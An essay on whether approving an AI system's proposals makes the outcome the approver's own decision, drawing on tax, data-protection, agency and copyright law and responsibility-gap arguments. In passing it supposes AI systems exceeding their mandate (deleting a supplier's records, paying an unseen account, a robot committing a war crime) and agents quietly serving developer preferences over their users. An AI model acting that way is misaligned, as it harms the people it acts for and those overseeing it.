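A patient takes the blood thinner that her cardiologist recommends. The cardiologist weighed the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding, and the patient may have no idea how. Taking the drug is still her act, and most people would say it was her decision. We would make very few decisions of our own if a decision stopped being ours whenever we followed advice without examining the value judgments in it.

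Zeiser grants that we cannot avoid relying on scientific studies and other people's testimony, and that attributability may be a matter of degree. He still thinks AI tools may pose a special problem because their developers make value judgements at many stages, often by intuition rather than a formal method. But cardiologists also rely on intuition.

A more convincing difference is that the patient can ask questions. She can tell the cardiologist that bleeding worries her more than a stroke does and see whether the advice changes. She can also assume that a doctor has absorbed roughly the values doctors are supposed to have. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue more generally that a manager who delegates can rely on a subordinate's training and check in conversation that she understands why something matters, but can't reliably do either with an AI agent. This is a good reason to demand more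 before treating a system's advice as part of one's own judgement, but it does not show that the advice can never become part of it. A system that dependably responded to such questions would be closer to the cardiologist.

Careless acts give a different reason to doubt that the gap matters much. A man who drives through a red light while reading a text message does not do it intentionally, and it expresses no view of his about that junction, but running the light is still his act and not the car's. Dana's approval in version B is the same kind of act. She paid £48,000 into an account she never looked at, and she still made the payment even though the choice of account expresses nothing about her.

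Zeiser himself remarks that we reveal a lot about ourselves by how sure we try to be of the facts before making decisions that may affect other people. By that standard, Dana's careless click does reflect a judgement about how much checking a payment deserves, though in version C her employer had already made that judgement for her.

### Choosing carefully from someone else's list

The system still influences an approver who reads every proposal closely, because she can weigh only what reaches her. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) examines a hiring process in which an AI system ranks the applicants, a meeting draws up a shortlist from the top of the ranking, and a manager makes the final choice. The manager may deliberate for days and make a real choice among the finalists, but the system alone excluded everyone below the cut-off, and no person ever saw them. If the best candidate was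 in sixtieth place, the manager cannot say why she turned him down, because she did not know he had applied. The closest anyone came to making a decision about him was choosing where to put the cut-off.

Dana has a similar blind spot, even in version A, if the system shows her only the invoices it proposes to pay. If it keeps holding back a small supplier's invoices, the supplier could go unpaid for months without anyone having decided that it should, however carefully Dana reads the invoices she sees.

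A series of careful approvals can also produce an outcome that nobody chose. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person faces a momentous choice as her own, and drifting, in which she moves by small steps without recognising what she is committing herself to. The paper argues that AI guidance can make drifting look like opting. It is about careers and other life-shaping choices. Routine approvals are smaller, but they can add up. A programmer might consider each of forty changes that an agent proposes, accept every one for good reasons, and then find that her company's product can run only on one cloud provider's servers. She can explain why she approved each change, but she may not have been aware that she was tying the company to that provider.

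## When does the law say that a human decided?

A court usually has to rule that an approval either was or was not a decision, even if a philosopher could call it partly one. The ruling may determine whether someone still owes a debt or can demand an explanation for a refused loan. Two well-known cases are hard to reconcile. Australian judges held that a tax officer had made no decision, even though he had sent a letter announcing one. In the EU, judges held that a credit score counted as a decision when a lender still chose whether to grant the loan.

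### The letter that nobody read

The Federal Court of Australia decided *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* in 2018. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

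Celantano and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked Celantano to put it in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it from another location, and he did not read it first. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, which included interest, by 30 January 2015. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid the full sum on the due date.

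Three weeks later, Celantano told the accountant that the office was still reviewing the request about interest. In May 2015 the office refused most of that request and demanded another $344,604.90 within 14 days. A year later it waived a small part of the interest, partly because Pintarich had borrowed money as a result of its letter. He went to court, arguing that the letter had already waived nearly all the interest, so the office had no power left to decide the matter again.

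All three appeal judges agreed that Pintarich had read the letter in the natural way, as an offer to settle both tax and interest. But two, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but nobody at the tax office had reached the conclusion it expressed. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay, but he had not decided to waive the interest, which he wrongly believed he had no authority to do.

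The majority took this test from a refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff, but new arguments arrived before the staff sent it out. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind; the dispute was whether he could still change it. The majority saw no reason not to apply the same test to an officer who had never made up his mind.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but not that they always do. In one case he cited, two organisers each asked a council for a permit to hold a beach polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. Granting one permit was also a decision to refuse the other, even if nobody at the council had thought about refusing it. Kerr added that a court's order is a decision even if it contains a slip and does not express what the judge intended. Judges can correct such a slip, but they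 cannot say that no order was made.

Kerr proposed asking whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. Celantano's letter passed, because the request was his to handle, he had the authority to waive the interest, and he meant to send a letter in response. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. Kerr also found it artificial for the office to stand by the payment date in the letter while disowning the rest.

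The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this because officials and automated systems increasingly depend on each other. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, agrees with him and cites a count of 29 provisions in Australian federal law that let computers make decisions on an official's behalf.

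Pintarich remained liable for most of the interest and had to pay the tax office's costs of the appeal. His accountant had already told the office that he could not borrow any more. According to Huggins, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Pintarich had also tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that it would be unjust to let the office go back on it after he had relied on it, but the judges would not let him raise these arguments for the first time on appeal. So the case shows only that an agency can deny having made a *decision*, not that it can always go back on a letter like this one.

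### Acting without deciding

Celantano sent the letter intentionally. By Davidson's standard, if the letter waived the interest, then Celantano waived it too, though not intentionally, just as the officer who mistook one battleship for another still sank the *Bismarck*. But a torpedo sinks a ship whatever the law is, while a letter cancels a debt only if the law gives it that effect. The theory of action can show that Celantano did not waive the interest intentionally, but not whether an unintended waiver binds the tax office.

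It is less clear how the majority's test applies to a rubber stamp. When Dana clicks "approve" after two seconds in version B, she reaches a conclusion of a sort, to let this payment go through. Celantano had not concluded even that much about the interest. A court could therefore apply the majority's test and find that Dana decided. The trial judge in *Pintarich* also required "a process of deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", and by that standard Dana did not decide. The majority relied on his findings but did not say how much thought a conclusion needs.

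Any rule that makes a decision depend on what an official was thinking creates an odd incentive. The tax office escaped the consequences of its letter because its officer had not read it, and it would have been worse off if he had been more careful. The best evidence that he had not read the letter was his own testimony.

The same rule can also protect people. Kerr observed that in most challenges to official action, the person affected is the one arguing that an apparent decision was not a real one. If an official cut someone's benefits by reflex, a rule that a reflexive act is not a decision might help her challenge the cut. Kerr's approach works better in both situations. He thought that an apparent decision often continues to have practical effect until a court sets it aside. Under this approach, the claimant can still challenge the cut, but an agency cannot use its own carelessness to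 take back a promise.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused credit to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

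OQ's case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case gave the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) its first chance to interpret the article.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the three conditions in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble the term includes "a measure" that affects someone, and the Court read it broadly enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. The calculation was plainly automated. The German court that referred the case had found that its effects were serious, since banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that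 calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Once the Court had treated the score as the decision, what happened at the bank no longer mattered. The judgment does not discuss whether anyone there looked at OQ's application, or for how long.

The Court read the article this way mainly because the alternative would leave a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, a person can ask whoever makes an automated decision about her for meaningful information about the logic involved. If SCHUFA's score had counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information. The lender might have owed it to her but could not have provided it, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

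Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling. The CJEU explained that Article 22 permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The German court seriously doubted that German law gave SCHUFA valid authorisation.

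Banks refuse almost everyone with a low score, but this does not show that they do so by reflex, just as the 95% agreement rate does not show this about Spanish police officers. A bank may have studied its losses for years and deliberately chosen the score below which it will not lend. It would then be deferring to SCHUFA as a considered policy, and the refusal would reflect the bank's judgement about risk as well as SCHUFA's calculation. OQ would need an explanation of her score just as much in that case, so the Court's reasoning would still hold.

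The ruling's scope is less certain. Herbert, a manager, rejected April because an accredited hiring system advised it. If he nearly always follows the system and another company runs it, its advice might itself be an automated decision under Article 22. If Herbert's own employer built the system, the argument about a gap is weaker, because the employer can find out how the system produced its advice, but the argument that "decision" has a broad meaning would still apply.

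### When a human review is only symbolic

Sometimes the same company runs the software and employs the people who check its output. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases by hand, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

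The CJEU asked how much the machine's output influenced the result, while the Amsterdam judges asked how much the humans contributed. The Amsterdam approach comes closer to distinguishing deliberate approval from a rubber stamp. Under it, a company in Uber's position also needs evidence of what its reviewers did, not only that it employed some.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making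 in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

The reform also changed the rules for decisions that no human made. The EU's article prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The UK now allows most of them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records, but the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks for it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as calling this a shift to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

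These safeguards do not apply when a human made the decision, so a British company benefits from showing that one did, whereas the Australian tax office benefited from showing that no human had decided.

What makes involvement meaningful? In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
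- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked cases. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the human took part. In an example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, a human has decided.

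Building the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in the system's later decisions, and Celantano only typed in the data. But the ICO also says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information, rather than applying a simple rule that a human has already set. For example, a shop's card reader makes no decision when it rejects a type of card that the owner has chosen not to accept. Celantano's template did not evaluate anything either. So on the ICO's approach, perhaps neither he nor the computer decided to waive Pintarich's interest.

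Data protection law protects individuals, so it would not cover an ordinary payment between companies. Suppose instead that Dana's system proposes withholding £4,000 from a self-employed plumber because his profile resembles those of past fraudsters, and that losing the money would affect him seriously. In version A, Dana reads the file and weighs the evidence, so her involvement is meaningful if she has had the right training. In version B, she has the authority to reject the proposal but does not review it. In version C, she cannot look at the data, so she could not meet the criteria however hard she tried. The decision to withhold the money is solely automated in both B and C, and her employer owes the plumber the safeguards.

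The first criterion is ambiguous. The ICO says that the review should "ensure actual impact on the outcome", but a reviewer who agrees with the system leaves the outcome as it was. Taken literally, this would mean that careful agreement never counts as a human decision. It makes more sense to ask whether the reviewer would have changed the outcome if the evidence had been different, which also separates deliberate approval from a rubber stamp.

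The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as "forthcoming". The ICO is also working on a statutory code, which it will take into account when enforcing the law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a separate call for evidence on AI agents will inform the code.

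Under the UK GDPR, ministers can also change the answer by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether certain kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. They could in principle declare that a two-second click is enough, which would change the plumber's rights without changing how much thought Dana gave to his invoice.

The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many of those using automation in recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

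The *Data Protection Act 2018* applies the same test to the police and other law enforcement bodies, but only for decisions with adverse effects. These bodies can withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The later review compensates for the missing safeguards, but the original decision still counts as automated.

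### Designing for attention

All these rules apply to decisions about particular people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies earlier, to the design of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR.

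Article 14 does not settle whether a human decided in a given case. A provider could satisfy it and still sell the system to a company where Dana clears sixty requests an hour. Awareness may also help less than the drafters hoped. Flawed recommendations misled even the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had trained in judging AI output critically.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This helps only if each would catch errors that the other missed.

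### Influence, authority and attention

Whether a human decided can depend on how much she influenced the outcome, whether she had the authority to change it, and how much attention she gave it. The CJEU looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, not how much any person did. Justice Kerr gave most weight to authority and to how the letter would appear to its recipient. The Australian majority considered what went on in the officer's mind. The ICO asks about influence, authority and attention.

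Reviewers often have some of these features without the others. Dana in version B has authority without attention. A doctor who studies every scan and always ends up agreeing with the software has attention and authority, but her influence does not appear in any statistics. A junior clerk may read each file closely and spot every error but have no power to change the result.

Authority, influence and attention also differ in how easy they are to prove. A job description can establish authority, and figures on how often people depart from a recommendation give some idea of influence, but attention leaves hardly any trace. Courts and regulators therefore have a practical reason to rely on authority and influence even when they care about attention. Companies, in turn, have a reason to produce documents that show authority, though an approver whose contract gives her full discretion may still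 have only nine seconds per case.

A theory of action tries to describe what people did. Courts also have to settle what should follow from it, so they may be justified in using "decision" differently. Customs officials can likewise tax tomatoes as vegetables even though they are botanically fruits. On most philosophical accounts, calculating OQ's score was not an action by the software, and perhaps no one at SCHUFA thought about her. The CJEU called the calculation a decision because someone had to be able to explain the result to her, and SCHUFA had the explanation. In the terms used earlier, the court was assigning answerability rather than determining who had acted.

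Kerr's dissent has a similar purpose, because people need to be able to rely on official letters without investigating what the sender had in mind. Pintarich's bank had lent money relying on the letter he received. The law of agency partly determines whether a signature or a position in an organisation can bind someone in this way.

For the same reason, an event can be a decision for one legal purpose and not for another. The Australian majority accepted that its test might not apply to every issue. A court could consistently hold that a careless refusal of benefits is enough of a decision for the claimant to challenge, but not enough of one to prevent the agency from considering her request properly later.

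But a purpose justifies a special use of the word only to the extent that the use serves that purpose. If ministers declared reflexive clicks to be meaningful human involvement in order to spare companies paperwork, the plumber would lose his right to contest the decision even though nobody had considered his case. The CJEU's approach also has a problem, because it makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers do, which SCHUFA may not be able to see. The same score could be a decision when one bank follows it and only information when another weighs it against everything else it knows.

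## Can signing for an act make it one's own?

A tenant who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent. Approving an AI system's proposal may work the same way. Dana's approval might make the payment hers because she was undertaking to treat it as hers, whether she studied the file for ten minutes or glanced at the screen for two seconds. An undertaking that makes another party's act count as one's own is an authorisation, or a ratification if it comes after the act.

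### Authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, compares owning an action to owning goods. He calls the person who acts in another's name the "actor" and the person who owns the act the "author". A contract the actor makes binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only "so far forth as is in their commission". If the actor pretended to have authority, the contract binds the actor alone.

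Dana's approval makes the payment the company's act, not hers, because the money belongs to the company and the company gave her the power to approve payments. Hobbes held that when the authority is evident, the obligation falls on the author (here, the company) and not on the actor (Dana). A supplier who goes unpaid can sue the company, but not Dana.

A signature can therefore authorise an act, which makes the act count as the signer's or her employer's. It can also certify something, which means that the signer vouches for it, as when she confirms that she has checked the account. Dana's approval authorises the payment on the company's behalf. If it also makes her personally responsible for anything, that is mainly because of what it certifies.

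Hobbes thought that things without reason could not be authors. An overseer can act in the name of a bridge, but the bridge cannot authorise him to do so. People who have lost their reason become authors of what a guardian did for them if they later recover and judge it reasonable. On this model, authorship depends on that judgement, so a person who clicks to approve an AI system's proposal without judging it would not become the author of the action.

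### Acting through a proxy

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one party's act can count as another's. A spokesperson's words count as her company's announcement because the company appointed her and gave her the message, and because the audience accepts announcements made this way. The company's authorisation both helps to cause her speech and makes it the company's announcement.

A party can authorise an act without knowing its details. Suppose a man gives an adviser power of attorney over his investments. When she trades, he counts as buying and selling. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy the particular shares she picks. Similarly, the company paid this supplier in version B just as much as in version A, even if nobody there did so intentionally.

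The represented party must give the authority, directly or through others. When a court-appointed guardian sells a child's property, we say that he acts for the child, but not that the child sold it. Some AI assistants could be in the guardian's position. If an employer installs a program, without an employee's agreement, that answers emails in her name, the replies are not hers. If she switches it on herself, they are much closer to being hers, even if she never reads them.

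Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig's account. He holds that an action by proxy consists of two events, the authorisation and the execution, and that the principal (the party represented) is its author only if the proxy stays within the power it was given. If a spokesperson announces a new policy in derogatory language, the company may be the author of the announcement but not of the wording. It may still *own* the wording, and so be responsible for it, as an employer owns the consequences of an employee's negligence. Likewise, if a payment system shows Dana one account and pays another, the company did not author that payment through her, though it may have to bear the loss.

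Garcia-Godinez also requires a proxy to be an autonomous agent that accepts the role, so an AI system that is only a tool cannot be a proxy. This does not relieve the person who uses it of responsibility, since she has acted with a tool. The theory of proxies is needed only if the system acts in its own right, and it is doubtful that such a system has accepted the role.

### Liability without making a difference

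A person can also become liable for what someone else does by authorising it. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) first argues that many supposed examples of this need no special explanation. Suppose I ask a friend to kill my enemy, with a 60% chance that he will, and he does. Or suppose I build a machine to kill my enemy that works 60% of the time, and it works. He thinks I am liable in both cases because I culpably caused a death. By this reasoning, if Dana is liable for a payment that her click caused, it doesn't matter whether the system in between is an agent.

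Bazargan-Forward holds that authorising an act can make a person liable for it even when their contribution made no difference. In his example, hundreds of criminals donate to a fund for hiring an assassin. The fund receives far more than it needs, so the murder would have happened without any one donation. He argues that each donor is still liable, because each accepted the organiser's promise to hire a killer and so made the organiser their agent. On his view, a person can be liable even when the agent does what was asked only by accident. If a disabled man asks a friend to clean his yard, and she happens to clean it without realising whose it is, he is liable if she recklessly damages the neighbour's orchids.

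A company could create the same situation by requiring approval from two of five managers. If all five approve a payment, no single approval is necessary, and each manager can say the payment would have gone out anyway. On Bazargan-Forward's account, this is no excuse, at least if a clerk has agreed to send whatever they approve. The account is harder to apply if software sends the money, because it requires someone to agree to act at the managers' behest.

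He also treats the relation as a matter of degree. It is stronger when the agreement is formal and the stakes are high, and a stronger relation makes the principal liable for more of what the agent does. But the relation makes the principal liable only for what the agent foreseeably does towards the agreed end. Approving a payment does not make a manager liable if the system deletes the supplier's records while making it.

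Garcia-Godinez denies that authorisation can work this way for wrongful acts. He thinks a person can authorise only what she is entitled to do herself, so nobody can authorise a murder, and a man who orders one has not killed by proxy. The disagreement makes no difference for an ordinary invoice, but it would matter if a programmer approved a command that broke into someone else's server. On his view, her approval could not authorise the break-in, but she could still be to blame for it as an accomplice or as its cause.

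### Approval before and after the act

The law of agency turns these ideas into rules. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard US definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law. Agency arises when a principal "manifests assent" to an agent acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. The principal's assent has to be visible to others, and her private thoughts matter much less.

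Authority given beforehand covers the acts the principal authorised and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives. Dana's approval is authority of this kind, since the system waits for it. By approving the payment on her screen, she authorises it in both version A and version B. On the question of authority, her mistake about who controlled the account doesn't help the company in either version.

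Ratification has a stricter rule. Suppose the system had paid first, without authority, and asked Dana to confirm the payment that evening. Under the *Restatement*, her ratification would normally bind her only if she knew the material facts. It would also bind her if she knew that she didn't know them and ratified anyway, because she then took the risk. A court may infer that she took this risk if she knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate but confirmed the payment without investigating.

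In version A, Dana reads the file and confirms the payment, believing that the account is the supplier's. She lacks a material fact and does not know that she lacks it, so her confirmation would not bind the company. In version B, she knows that she has not looked. If she has also noticed that the bank details are new, a court could find that she chose to take the risk, and her confirmation would then be binding. Her carelessness binds the company, whereas the Australian tax officer's carelessness in *Pintarich* let his office escape. (A fraudster could not enforce the payment in any case. The rule would have more effect if the system had signed an overpriced contract with an honest supplier.)

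Ratification is clearest when the principal knows exactly what went wrong. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a company founder whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He had not chosen those prices, but by deciding to honour them he made them his company's.

### Why an AI system is not a legal agent

Strictly, these rules do not apply to AI systems, because a legal agent must be a person. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the *Restatement*'s statement that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot have rights or owe duties, so it cannot consent to act for anyone or be held liable for breaking an agreement.

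A recent US case shows what follows from this. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued under a federal law against computer intrusion. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order, reasoning that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant". The court relied on the fact that the assistant works through the browser on the user's own machine. The judges left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access.

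Wu proposes asking whose task an AI agent was carrying out. He thinks where the software runs is a poor test, since agents increasingly run on their makers' servers. He would have courts presume that an agent carrying out a user's task shares her right of access, unless its maker used the session for its own ends. He draws on the principle in agency law that authority extends only as far as its purpose.

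Other scholars borrow different parts:

- Desai and Riedl use agency law as a specification of harms to avoid, and want engineers to build a duty of loyalty to the user into how they train AI systems.
- Kolt uses it to identify problems of information, discretion and loyalty. He warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with systems that work very fast and whose decisions people cannot interpret.
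- Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law has no adequate place for developers, who keep influencing an agent's actions while it purportedly acts for the user. She would adapt the law, not abandon it.

Lee's point is a problem for anyone who thinks a user's authorisation settles whose act it was. A client who hires an estate agent usually knows if someone else is paying her too. Dana cannot tell whether the system ranks suppliers by her company's interests or by a preference its developer built in. She authorised the payment she saw, but she has not authorised the developer to influence which payments she sees.

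### Signing for what a machine wrote

Lawyers have the most developed practice of signing for work they did not do. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal claims have a proper basis, to the best of his knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several of the cases he cited. He was not admitted to practise in the New York federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had not read any of the cases it cited. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the other side reported that it could not find them. But he also found that LoDuca had broken Rule 11 simply by signing the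 brief without making any inquiry.

LoDuca had not written the brief, and neither lawyer had written the fake judicial opinions. The judge ordered them to send his ruling to the real judges named on those opinions, so those judges would know about the false attribution. LoDuca was liable because, by signing, he vouched for a check that he had not made. The judge's penalty did not depend on treating the lawyers as the opinions' authors.

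Under Rule 11, though, whether a signature is binding still depends on what was in the lawyer's mind. A lawyer who looked up every case but was deceived by a well-forged database entry would have made a reasonable inquiry. If the same rule covered payments, Dana would be safe in version A and liable in version B. So the signature creates a duty to deliberate rather than replacing deliberation, and the signer is liable for neglecting that duty.

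The programmers who maintain Linux, an operating system kernel, have a similar rule. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants says that AI agents must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The human who submits the code has to review it and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line can name the AI model.

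Each maintainer who passes a contribution along adds a sign-off, and the project records the author separately, so a sign-off has never been a claim to have written the code. AI changes how much the signer can know. A programmer who receives code from a colleague can ask where it came from, but if a model produced the code, she may have to sign without any way to find out whether it closely copies someone else's work.

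In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the US Copyright Office considered whether accepting an AI output makes the user its author. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to be its author. One of its examples is a picture made from a detailed prompt for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper. The prompt left out much of what appeared in the picture, including the cat's breed and pose, and the system added an incongruous human hand.

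The Office was not persuaded by those who told it that a user could become the author of an output by adopting it as her own. Repeated prompting gives her more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. She can still hold copyright in what she contributes herself, for example by editing a picture or arranging several in a book.

Together, these rules can make a person liable for work she approves without making her its author. A programmer who signs off on a function that an AI system wrote, without changing it, may be liable if it infringes someone's copyright, but she may own no copyright in it herself.

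It is reasonable that signing for an act can make a person responsible for it without making her its author. Other people rely on the signature, so they need someone to answer for what it covers, and a person can take on that responsibility by saying that she does. Authorship depends on where something came from, which she cannot change by signing for it. A publisher, for example, does not become the author of a novel by accepting it.

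The law sometimes departs from this. In the US, an employer counts as the legal author of what employees create as part of their jobs, though a person still had to create it. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 went further. Under it, whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work counts as its author. Approving the finished work would not by itself make someone the author under that rule.

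"Author" also has two meanings here. In Hobbes's sense, the author of a payment is the party whose act it counts as, and Dana's click can make the company the author. In the Copyright Office's sense, the author is whoever the content came from. In version B, the choice of payee came from the system, or from the fraudster behind it, and signing for the payment can't change where that choice came from.

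### Accepting blame in advance

If a person can become liable by signing, perhaps she could sign for everything an AI system will do. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose this for military robots. They are answering Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if a fully autonomous robot committed a war crime. He reasoned that punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer, and that no human controlled its decision. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such robots.

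Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, in exchange for its prestige, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do. The acceptance has to be informed and free. If someone forces a commander to sign, the responsibility arguably falls on whoever forced her. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not deploy the robots.

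The proposal has a practical advantage over approving each action. A commander who will take the blame for everything has a reason to learn how the robots behave before she deploys them, whereas an approver with nine seconds per request can learn very little.

One could object that accepting blame does not make someone the agent. A mother who pays for a window her son broke did not break it, even if she promised the day before to pay. Champagne and Tonkens accept that the link they propose is not causal. They call the commander's responsibility "surrogate" and deny that a person must have caused an act to take moral responsibility for it.

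That may be right about some kinds of responsibility. A commander can bind herself to explain what happened, compensate the victims and resign. Hobbes called such a person a surety, someone who undertakes to do what another person has promised if that person fails to do it. But blame usually implies that someone did something wrong, and agreeing to be blamed doesn't make that true. If the commander tested the robots carefully and had good reasons to deploy them, people who blame her for the massacre are saying something false about her, even if she agreed to it in advance. If she was reckless, they can blame her for that without any prior agreement.

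It also matters who is asked to sign. Suppose Dana's contract says that approvers accept full responsibility for every payment the system makes. She did not choose the system, cannot switch it off, and may lose her job if she refuses to sign. Her acceptance would be neither as free nor as well rewarded as Champagne and Tonkens require. The finance director may never have seen the invoice, but he bought the system, set the quota and can withdraw both, so he is a much better candidate to sign the blank check.

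## Who is to blame when an approved action does harm?

If a contract can't make Dana blameworthy for whatever the system does, her blame must depend on what she did and what she could have done instead. Whether the payment was her act is a separate question, since in version A she made the payment but hardly deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, started from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what he does with a machine if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a system that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can do things that neither of them could have predicted, and Matthias thought it would then be unfair to hold either responsible. Sparrow's argument about military robots, which Champagne and Tonkens tried to answer, reaches a similar conclusion.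 He also rules out blaming the programmers, because they may have warned the army that the robot could choose a wrong target.

Adding an approver seems to close this gap. Both arguments depend on the machine doing something that no human foresaw and could have stopped, but an approver sees the particular action beforehand and can refuse it. In version A, adding an approver does close the gap. If Dana had read the file, spotted the forgery and paid anyway to spite her boss, nobody would have difficulty blaming her.

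Closing the gap, though, requires the approver to have knowledge and control, and she doesn't get either just by being present. In version C, Dana knows little more about the payment than if she had stayed at home. The company can still give the auditors Dana's name, which makes the gap harder to notice.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator nearest the failure may take the blame despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it by taking the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

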